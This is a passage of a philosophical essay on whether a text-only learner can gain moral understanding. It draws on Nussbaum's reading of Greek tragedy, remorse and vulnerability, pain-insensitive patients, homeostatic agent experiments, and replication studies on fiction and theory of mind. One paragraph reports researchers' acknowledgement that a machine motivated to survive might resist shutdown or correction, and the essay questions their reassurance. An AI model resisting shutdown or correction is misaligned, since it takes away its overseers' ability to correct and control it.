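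Gold knowledge is not always the most useful. Cath points out that a person who can't form mental images may be worse at imagining a room she has often been in than a good imaginer who has only seen a photograph of it. Werner adds that two people in the same situation may feel very different things. Another teacher who lost her classes might have been relieved. Her memories would then be a poor guide to Joan's evening, and a careful description of Joan could help her understand it better.

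A description can partly replace living through something if the reader has already had most of the experiences that make it up. Novels can convey a farewell party better than a new colour because nearly every reader has been embarrassed in company. A text-only learner has had no such experiences, and on Cath's scale it could reach bronze at most.

### What people blind from birth know about animals

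Research on blindness shows that bronze knowledge can be extensive. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked twenty people blind from birth and a group of sighted people to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size and height. The two groups largely agreed about everything except colour.

The result for colour is surprising because sighted people found colour easier to put into words than shape or texture. If the blind participants had mainly remembered what sighted people told them, such as that elephants are grey, they should have done best on colour. Their mistakes suggested that they were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, a method that helps much less with colour than with shape or texture. For example, someone who knows that bats are flying mammals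 can infer that they have fur and are shaped rather like birds.

A learner can therefore infer things from language that no one has stated. A text-only learner that had never read about a farewell party might infer from what it had read about work, pride and public speeches that Joan would find Petra's praise hard to bear. But the blind participants had bodies and four other senses, and had probably touched many furry animals. Their success shows that a learner can manage without one source of experience, but not that it can manage without any.

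### From the octopus to word ratings

In 2020, researchers were debating whether a machine could learn meaning from text alone. That year, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, the words and their order, cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them faces an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

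This has failed as a prediction about usefulness. Language models routinely give sensible advice about situations they have never been in, partly because people have written so much about things like bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could still deny that the models know what a bear is. More recent studies have tried to determine which parts of a concept a model can learn from text.

Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of thousands of words with people's. Some ratings covered non-sensory features, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, and others covered how strongly people experience that meaning through each sense or through actions with each part of the body. The models matched people best on the non-sensory features, less well on the sensory ones and worst on the movement-related ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*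 (2023), they concluded that learners can pick up the emotional side of concepts from language alone.

This is encouraging for moral learning, since Joan's story depends on emotions much more than on colours or movements. But a model can rate humiliation as very unpleasant because people write about it that way, which is again bronze knowledge. Emotions may also be less separate from the body than the ratings suggest. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites research in which people describing emotion concepts relied heavily on sensations inside the body. It also repeated two earlier human studies on 21 language models, asking for the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. However, it found features inside Google's Gemma models that corresponded to sensory, social and internal states, so the models may represent such things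 without drawing on them as people do.

### A map without a starting point

Text seems to transmit how experiences relate to one another. Suppose people rate how different three hurts feel. They put being teased and being snubbed 2 apart, being snubbed and being betrayed 3 apart, and being teased and being betrayed 5 apart. A learner can place the three on a line at 0, 2 and 5. But 10, 12 and 15 would fit just as well, and so would 0, −2 and −5, because the ratings fix only the distances.

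In the simplest form of imaginative scaffolding, a reader who has been teased and snubbed can match two points on the map to feelings she remembers, then work out roughly where betrayal lies. Real feelings differ in many ways at once, so she would need more than two points. A text-only learner could have the same map, or a more detailed one, without having had any of the feelings on it. Models do learn part of the map, at least for colour. *The Grounding Gap* also cites a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues recovered some of the structure of colour perception from text alone.

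The map is enough for many moral tasks. A learner with it can predict that Petra's speech will hurt Joan more than a stranger's rudeness would, and advise Petra not to give it. But text may not convey what the hurt is like, and if Paul is right, more text would not help.

Image input extends the map. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text came closer to people's ratings of visual features. In the 2023 version, they suggest that a learner might need only partial access to the senses to form concepts like ours, though they also found that adding more sensory input did not steadily improve results. But a photograph of Joan's face shows only how humiliation looks from across the room, which novelists already describe. The photograph would give a model a starting point on the map only if the model experienced something when processing it, and a match with human ratings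 can't establish that.

Training by acting makes a bigger difference because it partly answers Currie's complaint that nothing checks the result. A model that writes a program and runs it can check its prediction against the result. Similarly, a model that gave people advice and learned what happened next could find that it had misjudged how much a public compliment can hurt. Its map would then depend less on what novelists chose to write, but it would still be a map of other people's feelings unless the model can feel being corrected.

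## Vulnerability and tragedy

A learner could model other people's feelings in detail and still have nothing of its own to lose. Joan could lose her classes, her closest friend and perhaps her memory. In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), Nussbaum argues that good human lives depend on things like these that luck can destroy, and that Greek tragedy teaches this by making its audience feel it. If moral understanding depends on being at risk oneself, a text-only learner lacks a condition for that understanding as well as some sensations.

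### Agamemnon at Aulis

Plato's Socrates tells his judges that nothing can harm a good man. If he is right, the losses people weep over in tragedies don't really matter. Nussbaum agrees with the tragic poets that they do.

In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet is sailing to punish Troy, with Zeus's approval, when bad winds trap it at Aulis. The goddess Artemis will let it go only if its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. If he refuses, he disobeys Zeus and his men go on starving. Whatever he chooses, he will do something terrible, though he is, as Martha Nussbaum puts it in a television interview with Bill Moyers, "a king who's trying to do his best".

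Nussbaum thinks sacrificing Iphigenia may be the better choice, and that the chorus blames Agamemnon mainly for how he makes it. At first he weeps and says both courses are dreadful. Once he has decided, he speaks as if it were right to want the killing, and his men gag Iphigenia and lift her over the altar like a goat. He seems to think an act can't be horrible if it is the best one available. Nussbaum disagrees, because Iphigenia's claim on her father doesn't disappear when something outweighs it. A better man might have done the same, but with horror, and would never have made peace with it.

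Luck can also damage a person's character. In Euripides' *Hecuba*, the enslaved queen of Troy bears her daughter's death with dignity. Then she learns that Polymestor, a friend to whom she had entrusted her youngest son, has murdered the boy for gold. She and her women kill Polymestor's sons and blind him. Nussbaum argues that being good to other people involves trusting them, so a betrayal can destroy part of what made someone good. For example, a woman who loses her job because someone she confided in betrayed her may also stop confiding in anyone.

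Most adults already know that luck ruins good people, and anyone can learn it from a single sentence. Nussbaum thinks the audience of a tragedy gains more than this knowledge, because she believes emotions contain beliefs. A spectator who pities Iphigenia's family is acknowledging that a child's death is a real loss. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that people pity others for misfortunes they could imagine suffering themselves, and that those who think themselves safe from everything feel no pity. An invulnerable spectator could therefore follow the plot without feeling pity.

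But tears show only what the audience values. A Stoic, who thinks that virtue is the only good, would say that tragedies give people practice in valuing the wrong things. To answer him, Nussbaum needs arguments as well as plays. Aristotle supplies two: nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good, and it is absurd to say that a man under torture is flourishing because he is virtuous. Most people will find these arguments convincing, but they could be convinced without seeing a tragedy.

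### Why Odysseus goes home

In the essay "Transcending Humanity", Nussbaum asks whether people should want to escape luck altogether. The goddess Calypso offers Odysseus a life with her in which he will never age or die. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful and will grow old, but he chooses to go home.

Nussbaum thinks his choice makes sense because much of what he values would be impossible without human limits. Courage involves risking death or serious harm for something worthwhile, so beings who can't suffer either have no use for it. Parents who give up food for a hungry child show a kind of generosity that couldn't exist if no child could starve. Aristotle found it ridiculous to imagine gods facing dangers bravely or paying back deposits. *Friendship and Tragedy*, in First Things, describes the life Nussbaum is looking for as one that belongs to neither gods nor animals,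 in which people control what they can and stay open to luck.

This argument works only for some virtues. An immortal could still lie, cheat or keep a promise. The argument also doesn't show that danger is good overall, since nobody would start an epidemic to give nurses a chance to be brave. Nussbaum agrees that people should fight disease and hunger. She objects to wishing away every limit at once, because people who got that wish would no longer have the lives they wanted to improve.

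MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) is about a more ordinary kind of vulnerability. Everyone begins life helpless, most people end it needing care, and illness or injury can make anyone dependent in between. MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers have usually written as if their readers were healthy adults and the sick and disabled were other people. He criticises Aristotle's ideal of the great-souled man, who is ashamed to receive help and prefers to forget it. MacIntyre thinks people learn to reason about their own good only because others looked after them without knowing whether they would be repaid. He concludes that they owe similar care to others, including people too disabled to return it.

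### The lorry driver's regret

Misfortune can also change what a person has to answer for. In "Moral Luck" (1976), Williams describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Anyone who saw the accident would regret it, but the driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, because he killed the child. He may want to do something for the parents, even if the insurance company has already paid. His friends will rightly tell him that he couldn't have stopped in time, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and felt no worse than a passenger would.

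The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita makes a stronger claim about remorse. In *Good and Evil* (1991), he discusses a Dutch woman who sheltered three Jews during the war. She asked them to leave because she was involved in a plot to kill Hitler and feared that their discovery would ruin it. The Nazis caught and murdered them, and she later said that Hitler had made her a murderess. Gaita thinks her remorse showed her something true, the reality of the people she had sent away, even though many people would defend her decision. If she had cried out that she had broken a rule all rational people would accept, it would have sounded like a parody, because her words would have left those people out.

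Remorse can also mislead. People blame themselves for deaths they had nothing to do with, so the feeling alone can't prove that someone did wrong. Gaita's point holds best when the facts are already clear and the person is only now taking in what they mean.

### A god, a healthy doctor and a cruel father

These writers can seem to agree that morality is only for the vulnerable, but that could mean three things. The knowledge thesis is that only a vulnerable being can know what is at stake in a moral situation. The care thesis is that only such a being can care about what is at stake. The standing thesis is that only such a being can speak with moral authority or answer for what it does.

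Homer's Zeus is a useful test because he can't die. In the *Iliad* he watches his mortal son Sarpedon go to his death at Troy, thinks of saving him, and sheds a rain of blood when he decides not to. He knows what Sarpedon will lose and cares about it, which counts against the knowledge thesis. It also suggests that the care thesis is true simply because anyone who loves something that can be destroyed can be hurt by its loss. Zeus became vulnerable by caring about Sarpedon, without having a mortal body himself. If he tried to console Agamemnon, his grief would also give his words some weight that the words of a god who had never lost anything would lack.

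A cancer doctor who has never been ill knows better than most new patients what the disease and its treatment will do to them. She may lack only the knowledge of what it is like. She can care about her patients, and no court would excuse her negligence because of her good health. But a frightened patient may believe "you can get through this" more readily from someone who did. The standing thesis therefore holds that having lived through something can add authority, but people can be answerable without it. The doctor is still mortal, so her case tests only whether she needs to have had this particular misfortune.

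Having suffered doesn't guarantee that someone will judge another person's suffering accurately either. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* cites a study in which nurses, who had presumably all been in pain at some point, rated the pain of heart patients. Their ratings agreed with the patients' own 60% of the time, were too low 27.6% of the time and were too high 12.4% of the time.

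A man whose father beat him may beat his own son, even though he knows exactly what it is like. His case is consistent with the three theses, which say only that vulnerability is necessary, but it shows that vulnerability isn't enough. He is fully answerable, yet his suffering gives him little authority on how to raise children. Pain may even make people less caring. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that injured people scored lower than healthy ones on concern for others, and concluded that chronic pain makes people less inclined to respond helpfully.

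### People who have never felt pain

The few people born unable to feel physical pain come closer than Zeus to a real test of the knowledge thesis, at least for one kind of harm. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, reports that the twelve didn't wince or pull away when researchers pricked them, pinched them or touched them with something at 0 or 50 degrees Celsius.

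The patients and a comparison group took three tests. In the first, they read descriptions of painful events, such as having a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. The two groups gave similar ratings. They were also about equally ready to infer pain from faces. But the patients gave significantly lower and more varied ratings to video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which they could neither see the person's face nor hear a cry. The clips also upset them less. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings for both clips and faces.

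So the patients had learned from other people how much a drilled tooth hurts, and they could recognise pain when somebody showed it. They had more trouble judging pain from the fall alone. Perhaps they had heard people discuss dentists more often than gymnastics accidents, though the study didn't test this.

Danziger's team later scanned the brains of thirteen such patients and thirteen other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two regions associated with pain, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. The team suggested that this activity reflects how distressing the scene is, rather than a copy of the pain. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. These patients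 may have been compensating by thinking harder about how the other person felt.

Experiments that dull ordinary people's pain have had mixed effects on their empathy. According to *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, earlier studies found that people whose pain was relieved by a placebo also showed less empathy for pain. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a placebo gel that dulled pain in 45 people's right hands didn't reduce their empathy for injuries to other people's right hands. So a person's own pain may contribute to empathy without supplying a matching sensation for each injury.

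All this is evidence against a strict version of the knowledge thesis, on which nobody can judge a harm she has never felt. It is weaker evidence about a text-only learner. The patients did well with written descriptions, the only kind of material such a learner has. But they also had bodies that could be injured, often without their noticing, and Jarrett suggests that they may have understood physical pain by drawing on their own grief or rejection, which the learner would not have.

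### Adam's app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) uses Gaita's ideas to argue for the standing thesis. In his example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam asks a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well that night.

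Sparrow contrasts Adam, who is shallow, with Brian, who sensibly uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but the decision about Zack belongs to Adam, and if he comes to regret it, he will regret what *he* did. Other people can still advise him. Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from those whose lives show that they understand what is at stake, which is why a sentence can be profound from one speaker and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and it lacks the face and body by which people tell real remorse from pretence. Sparrow concludes that it can advise Adam only as a book can.

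The example shows that Adam did something wrong, but the app may not be the cause. If he had rung a wise uncle, done what he was told and slept well, he would have been just as shallow. If he had asked the app what he might be overlooking, then sat up half the night thinking about its answer, he would have taken the decision seriously. Sparrow allows that theoretical advice can come from anyone, so he could accept this use of the app.

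His comparison with books is also less damaging than it sounds. Karl Marlantes's book about war has authority because he fought in one, and readers can learn that without seeing his face. A machine that passed on his words would not acquire his authority, but it could tell Adam whose words they were. Naming the source wouldn't make the machine answerable for its advice. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots often produce the words of an apology, while a serious apology expresses remorse and takes responsibility. If the app's advice turned out badly and the app said sorry, Adam would have no reason to feel that anyone had taken responsibility for the advice, unless its makers did.

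### Giving a machine something to lose

Some researchers respond to such arguments by trying to make machines vulnerable. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose robots with a form of homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their internal states within the limits they need to survive. They suggest that such robots might have something like feelings and care about what they do. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) add that artificial empathy without feeling encourages sociopathic behaviour, because it gives a machine insight into people without concern for them. Damasio, a neuroscientist, says in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

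A robot vacuum cleaner already regulates one internal state, its battery charge, by returning to its charger. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) observes that people don't readily credit it with feelings when its battery is low. So regulating an internal state isn't obviously the same as having something at stake, and the proposals need to specify what else is required.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether simulated agents with needs of their own would help one another. In their simplest game, one agent, the Possessor, has food and its Partner has none. Each has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at every step. The Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner. The game ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor learns to reduce a quantity called drive, which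 is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is high and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is low.

Passing food does nothing for the Possessor's own energy, so it rarely learned to pass any. Letting it observe the Partner's energy made no real difference. It became generous only when the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

A hungry Partner now adds 1.50 to the Possessor's drive and a fed one adds only about 0.03, so the Possessor benefits from feeding it. In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry the food and infer the Partner's state from its outward expressions. When the Possessor used these inferences only as information, the pair survived for about 350 steps on average. When the inferred hunger also counted towards its own drive, they survived for up to 2,812.

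The uncoupled Possessor resembled the cruel father. It was vulnerable and had information that its Partner was hungry, yet it ate the food itself. The Partner had nothing to offer in return, but that isn't the whole explanation. In another version, both agents could move about, and an accident could leave either of them helpless until the other brought food. They depended on each other much as MacIntyre's people do, yet they didn't learn to help unless the researchers coupled their drives. These were very small networks, and a better planner might have found that keeping the other agent alive improved its own chances of survival.

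The experiment also leaves the care thesis untested, because every agent had needs of its own. The term for its Partner's hunger made the Possessor generous, and a programmer could include that term without the one for the Possessor's own hunger. Even then, the result might not be care. An agent designed to lower a number might do so by feeding the hungry or, in a less restricted world, by learning not to look at them. The Dutch woman's remorse was about her guests, and she wouldn't have considered forgetting them an improvement.

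Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that concern for others can grow out of self-preservation. They describe agents that can break down permanently and therefore try to keep as many future options open as they can. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so an agent often benefits from keeping them well too. Over time, it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. The paper cites Yoshida and Man's result as support for extending the self in this way, but in that experiment the researchers made the extension themselves.

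MacIntyre's emphasis on people who can never repay their carers raises a further difficulty. The paper mentions elderly care as a use for such machines. A man with advanced dementia may do nothing to widen a robot's future options, yet he is the person who most needs it to care. The researchers could answer that by then the robot would value him for himself, but they would have to show this.

They also acknowledge the danger that a machine motivated to survive might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be worse, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares our priorities. That is possible, but people have often fought equally vulnerable neighbours for food. If the project succeeded completely, its makers would also have created something that could suffer, and they would owe it the kind of care they had hoped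 it would show them.

### Knowing the stakes at second hand

A learner may not need to be vulnerable itself to know what is at stake. The healthy doctor learned most of what she knows about cancer from patients and textbooks, and Danziger's patients, who cannot feel pain, learned about dental pain from people who can. A text-only learner could read what drivers have written after fatal accidents, and then tell the lorry driver's friends that "it wasn't your fault" is true but may not help much on the first evening, and that the driver may want to write to the child's parents. This would be knowledge of what matters to the driver, even if nothing mattered to the learner.

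Second-hand knowledge is least reliable where nobody has described the harm. The accident clips suggest this risk, since the patients underestimated pain when no one showed it. In Aeschylus, Iphigenia is gagged, but the chorus reports that she begged each of her killers for pity with her eyes. A learner that has the play can take this into account, though many real victims had no one to write down how they looked.

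A defender of the knowledge thesis can also say that knowing the stakes means more than being able to list them. Agamemnon called his daughter the glory of his house shortly before he had her killed. In between, he lost his horror at killing her, though he could still have listed the stakes. If that horror was itself a way of knowing what he was doing, as Nussbaum and Gaita both think, some moral knowledge can't be separated from care, and a learner without care would lack it. But such a learner could still learn from Aeschylus's chorus that Agamemnon's change of heart was a bad sign.

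## Whether reading fiction changes readers

Agamemnon's story can show an audience what it looks like when a man stops feeling horror at what he is doing. Studying the play won't reveal whether it changes the audience. Psychologists have tried to find out whether fiction changes readers by giving some people fiction to read, giving others something else or nothing, and then testing everyone. They have mostly tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They have measured moral judgement and prejudice less often, and conduct hardly at all.

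### The eyes test

Kidd and Castano (2013) reported the best-known experiments in *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind*, published in *Science*. They expected literary fiction to have a stronger effect than popular fiction. They argued that characters in popular fiction mostly serve the plot, while literary characters often behave unpredictably, so readers have to work out what is going on in their minds. One of the five experiments compared literary fiction with non-fiction. The other four compared it with popular fiction, and two of those also included people who read nothing.

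The fifth experiment was the largest, with 356 people. The literary texts included Alice Munro's "Corrie", and the popular ones included a detective story by Dashiell Hammett. Afterwards everyone took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which has 36 photographs showing only a person's eyes. For each one, the participant picks the word that fits best from four options, such as "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful". People who had read a literary story scored 1.25 points higher on average than people who had read a popular one, after adjustment for age, education and other differences.

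Kidd and Castano claimed only that reading literary fiction temporarily improves theory of mind. Their university, The New School (2013), announced the result more grandly, describing the skills involved as fundamental to "functional societies".

Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, gave two reasons for doubt. Adults have spent their lives working out what other people think and feel, so it isn't clear why reading a few more pages should make them better at it. The statistics also looked fragile. Psychologists usually call a difference significant if, with no real effect, a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time. If literary fiction had a solid effect, this figure should have been far below 5% in most of the experiments, but in three of the four comparisons with popular fiction it was between 4%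 and 6%. Results can cluster like this when researchers report only their more favourable analyses, though four results are too few to show that anyone did.

### Repeating the experiment

Panero and colleagues (2016), in *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, repeated the experiment with 792 people across three research groups. They randomly assigned participants to read literary fiction, popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Those who read literary fiction did no better on the eyes test than any of the others.

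Kidd and Castano replied that the three groups had included people who hadn't really read the texts and others who had skipped a test of reading habits, and had failed to assign people properly at random. When they removed the people they objected to, readers of literary fiction scored significantly higher than readers of popular fiction. Panero's team answered in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind* (2017) that the original pattern of results still hadn't appeared. Both sides can be right, because the original claim was that literary fiction improves theory of mind more than several alternatives do, not just more than popular fiction does.

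A larger project, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018), then repeated 21 experiments from the two journals and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of them. Kidd and Castano's experiment was among the eight that did not replicate, even after the team collected more data.

Van Kuijk and colleagues, despite their doubts, had more success when they repeated the fifth experiment with the same stories. Among the 393 people who remained after exclusions, the literary readers scored 1.46 points higher than the popular ones, a slightly bigger gap than in the original. But the team had already analysed the same data for a Dutch journal, with slightly different exclusion rules, and found no effect. The main difference was in how they treated fast readers. For the Dutch paper they excluded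 anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on any single page, but for the later one they excluded only people who averaged less than thirty seconds a page. They admit that the stricter rule may be better, since someone who races through a page hasn't read the story as instructed.

Kidd and Castano also tried to replicate their original result. *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind* (2019) reports three experiments whose plans they had registered in advance, so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. One experiment replicated the result, and the other two were too imprecise to count for or against it.

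FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists four failures, one mixed result and one success. The tally is slightly misleading because the success and one of the failures are two analyses of the same data, from van Kuijk and colleagues. They preferred to pool the scores from six experiments, including Kidd and Castano's. Readers of literary fiction then scored 0.79 points higher than readers of popular fiction, but the data were compatible with anything from a tiny disadvantage to an advantage of about 1.7 points.

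The test itself is also a problem. People with larger vocabularies do better on it, probably because it asks them to choose between words for moods. If literary prose makes readers pay closer attention to words, they might gain a point without understanding anyone better.

### What an effect of 0.15 means

Fiction of any kind might help compared with non-fiction or no reading, whether or not literary fiction beats popular fiction. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, combined 14 studies with random assignment, covering about 3,450 people. The average effect on social cognition was 0.15.

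The effect size of 0.15 is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. If fiction had no effect, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen non-reader 50 times in 100. With an effect of 0.15, this happens about 54 times in 100. On the eyes test, where the standard deviation is a little over four points, an effect of 0.15 is about two-thirds of a point out of 36.

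Even this small effect was uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.02 to 0.29, and leaving out any one of four studies would have left the average just short of statistical significance. Results ranged from −0.55, where fiction readers did worse, to 1.51.

*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) later combined 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants. The team registered its methods in advance and included Currie and Friend, two philosophers who have questioned how much readers learn from fiction. The analysis covered five times as many experiments and a wider range of outcomes, but the average effect was almost the same, at 0.14, with a narrower interval of 0.06 to 0.21.

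Reading a short piece of fiction probably has a small effect on the tests people take straight afterwards. But the effect averaged 0.18 in published results and only 0.04 in unpublished ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That gap just missed significance, but it suggests that some experiments with disappointing results remain unpublished and uncounted. Fiction also had a smaller advantage over non-fiction (0.10) than over no reading (0.23), so part of the benefit seems to come from reading of any kind.

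*Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, another meta-analysis, reports a larger effect, 0.27, on theory of mind and on understanding others' emotions. But that figure comes from only eight results, and its interval, from 0.10 to 0.44, includes the lower estimates.

These figures also explain why single experiments disagree so much. The typical experiment in Wimmer and colleagues' collection had about 50 people in each group. If the true effect is 0.14, an experiment of that size has an 11% chance of producing a significant result. Any significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because a difference has to reach about 0.4 to be significant in an experiment that small, which is nearly three times the true effect.

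Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculate that a researcher would need 551 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. Panero's study divided 792 participants among four conditions, with about 200 in each. Its result is strong evidence against the large effect reported in *Science*, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

### Readers of a lifetime

Nobody expects one short story to have the effect that years of reading might. Psychologists usually study long-term reading by estimating how much fiction people have read and comparing that with their test scores. Many people exaggerate how much they read when asked directly, so researchers often use the Author Recognition Test instead. One version lists 130 names, half of them invented. People tick the names they recognise as authors and lose a point for each invented name they tick.

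Micah Mumper and Richard Gerrig combined 30 such studies in 2017. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. According to Wimmer and colleagues' summary, reading fiction had a correlation of 0.21 with understanding other minds and 0.07 with empathy. The figures for non-fiction were 0.09 and 0.05. A correlation of 0.21 means that differences in fiction reading are associated with about 4% of the variation in scores for understanding other minds.

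But people who are good at understanding others may enjoy novels more. A third factor, such as verbal ability, could also lead people both to read more fiction and to understand others better. In their second meta-analysis, covering 114 studies and about 30,500 people, Wimmer and colleagues found that lifetime reading of fiction had a correlation of 0.43 with verbal ability, far higher than with any social skill. Since verbal ability also helps with the eyes test, it may explain some of the apparent link between reading novels and understanding people. Panero and colleagues also found that people who recognised more authors did better on the eyes test, but they leave open whether reading makes people more perceptive, attracts people who already are, or both.

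Random assignment removes this problem, since the researcher decides who reads what, but the assigned reading is usually very short. Half of the assignments in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments were between 1,500 and 6,000 words, while *Middlemarch* has more than 300,000. If fiction trains a skill, people who read more should gain more, but the experiments showed no such trend. The team suggests that a story may only "warm up" abilities people already have, as a few minutes of mental arithmetic might make someone quicker at the next sum. They add that the assignments were too short to test the training idea properly.

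Longer reading assignments may have a larger effect. Pino and Mazza (2016), in *The Use of "Literary Fiction" to Promote Mentalizing Ability*, randomly assigned 214 people to read a whole book of literary fiction, non-fiction or science fiction, and tested them before and after. Their results were among the largest in Dodell-Feder and Tamir's collection. This is encouraging, but it is only one study, and it relied on the same kinds of test.

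The participants were also a narrow group, mostly between about 20 and 34 years old. Takahashi, Himichi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?* that the experiments before theirs had all taken place in Western countries.

### Moral judgement and prejudice

Someone can understand people without judging them well. Murdoch's Julius King, for example, is both perceptive and cruel. Wimmer and colleagues' results let us compare several outcomes. Intervals are in brackets.

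| Outcome | Effect of a reading assignment | Correlation with lifetime reading of fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| Understanding other minds | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Moral thinking | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Judgements of other social groups | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) |

Of the four outcomes, only moral thinking has no significant result in either column. Its measures vary widely. Some assess how important morality is to a person's identity, and others have people judge invented cases. The figures don't prove that fiction has no effect on moral thinking, since the intervals include small benefits, and the differences between outcomes in the experiments weren't significant either. But the significant results are all for other outcomes, so this research doesn't show that novels improve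 moral judgement.

Two studies found no consistent link between reading fiction and moral thinking. In *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach*, Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2021) tested 150 students and found no evidence that those who had read more fiction were better at social or moral thinking. In their 2019 experiments, Kidd and Castano also measured how much weight people give to intentions when they judge an act. They expected literary readers to give more weight, for example by being readier to excuse someone who poisons a friend by accident. Of the three experiments, one had a result in the expected direction, one had a result that wasn't significant, and one had a result in the opposite direction.

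The most hopeful individual studies concern prejudice. Dan Johnson and colleagues gave some people an extract from Shaila Abdullah's novel *Saffron Dreams*, whose heroine is a Muslim woman in New York, and found less prejudice against Arab Muslims among them than among people who hadn't read it. In a related experiment, readers of the extract were less inclined to sort racially ambiguous faces into separate races. The most extreme result in Dodell-Feder and Tamir's collection, the 1.51, also comes from this group's work. It is ten times the average effect, so it is more likely to shrink than to stay that large when someone repeats the experiment.

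Loris Vezzali and colleagues tried a longer programme with 34 Italian schoolchildren, who read and discussed passages from the Harry Potter books once a week for six weeks. Some read passages about prejudice, such as one where a boy insults Hermione because her parents aren't wizards. The others read neutral passages, such as one where Harry buys his first wand. Afterwards, the children who had read about prejudice had better attitudes towards immigrants, but only if they identified with Harry. This suggests that a story about prejudice can reduce prejudice when an adult discusses it with children who identify with the hero, though much of the effect may have come from the discussions. The study doesn't show that fiction in general reduces prejudice, because both groups read Harry Potter.

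The average effect on judgements of other groups was 0.14, about the same as for understanding minds, but the results varied so much that the true average could be zero or more than twice as large. Averaging may also hide harm. Wimmer and colleagues cite Friend and Kris Goffin's argument that experiments like Johnson's show only that some fiction can reduce prejudice, and that other fiction is more likely to increase it. Researchers who want to reduce prejudice choose stories that seem suitable, whereas ordinary readers also meet the crude stereotypes that worried Nussbaum. Fewer than a fifth of the experimental results concerned undesirable ways of thinking, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the fiction people normally read does more good than harm.

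### From feeling to conduct

The literary scholar Suzanne Keen doubts that empathy for characters leads people to behave more generously. In *Empathy and the Novel* (2007), she suggests that readers may feel for characters so freely because the characters are invented. Unlike a real stranger who needs help, a character can't cheat the reader or ask for money, so the reader has no reason to be on guard. If Keen is right, how easily a reader feels for Joan at her farewell party is a poor sign of what that reader would do for a colleague in the same position.

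There is little evidence on whether fiction makes readers more helpful. Dodell-Feder and Tamir's meta-analysis included only one measure of helpful behaviour. In a separate study, Johnson had people read a short story and then dropped some pens, as if by accident. Those who had been more absorbed in the story were more likely to help pick them up. But picking up pens is a very small kindness, and since everyone had read the same story, helpful people may simply be more easily absorbed.

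The meta-analysis of persuasion that Slugan discusses found that fiction influenced behaviour. But using a story to persuade people to do a particular thing is different from making them kinder in general.

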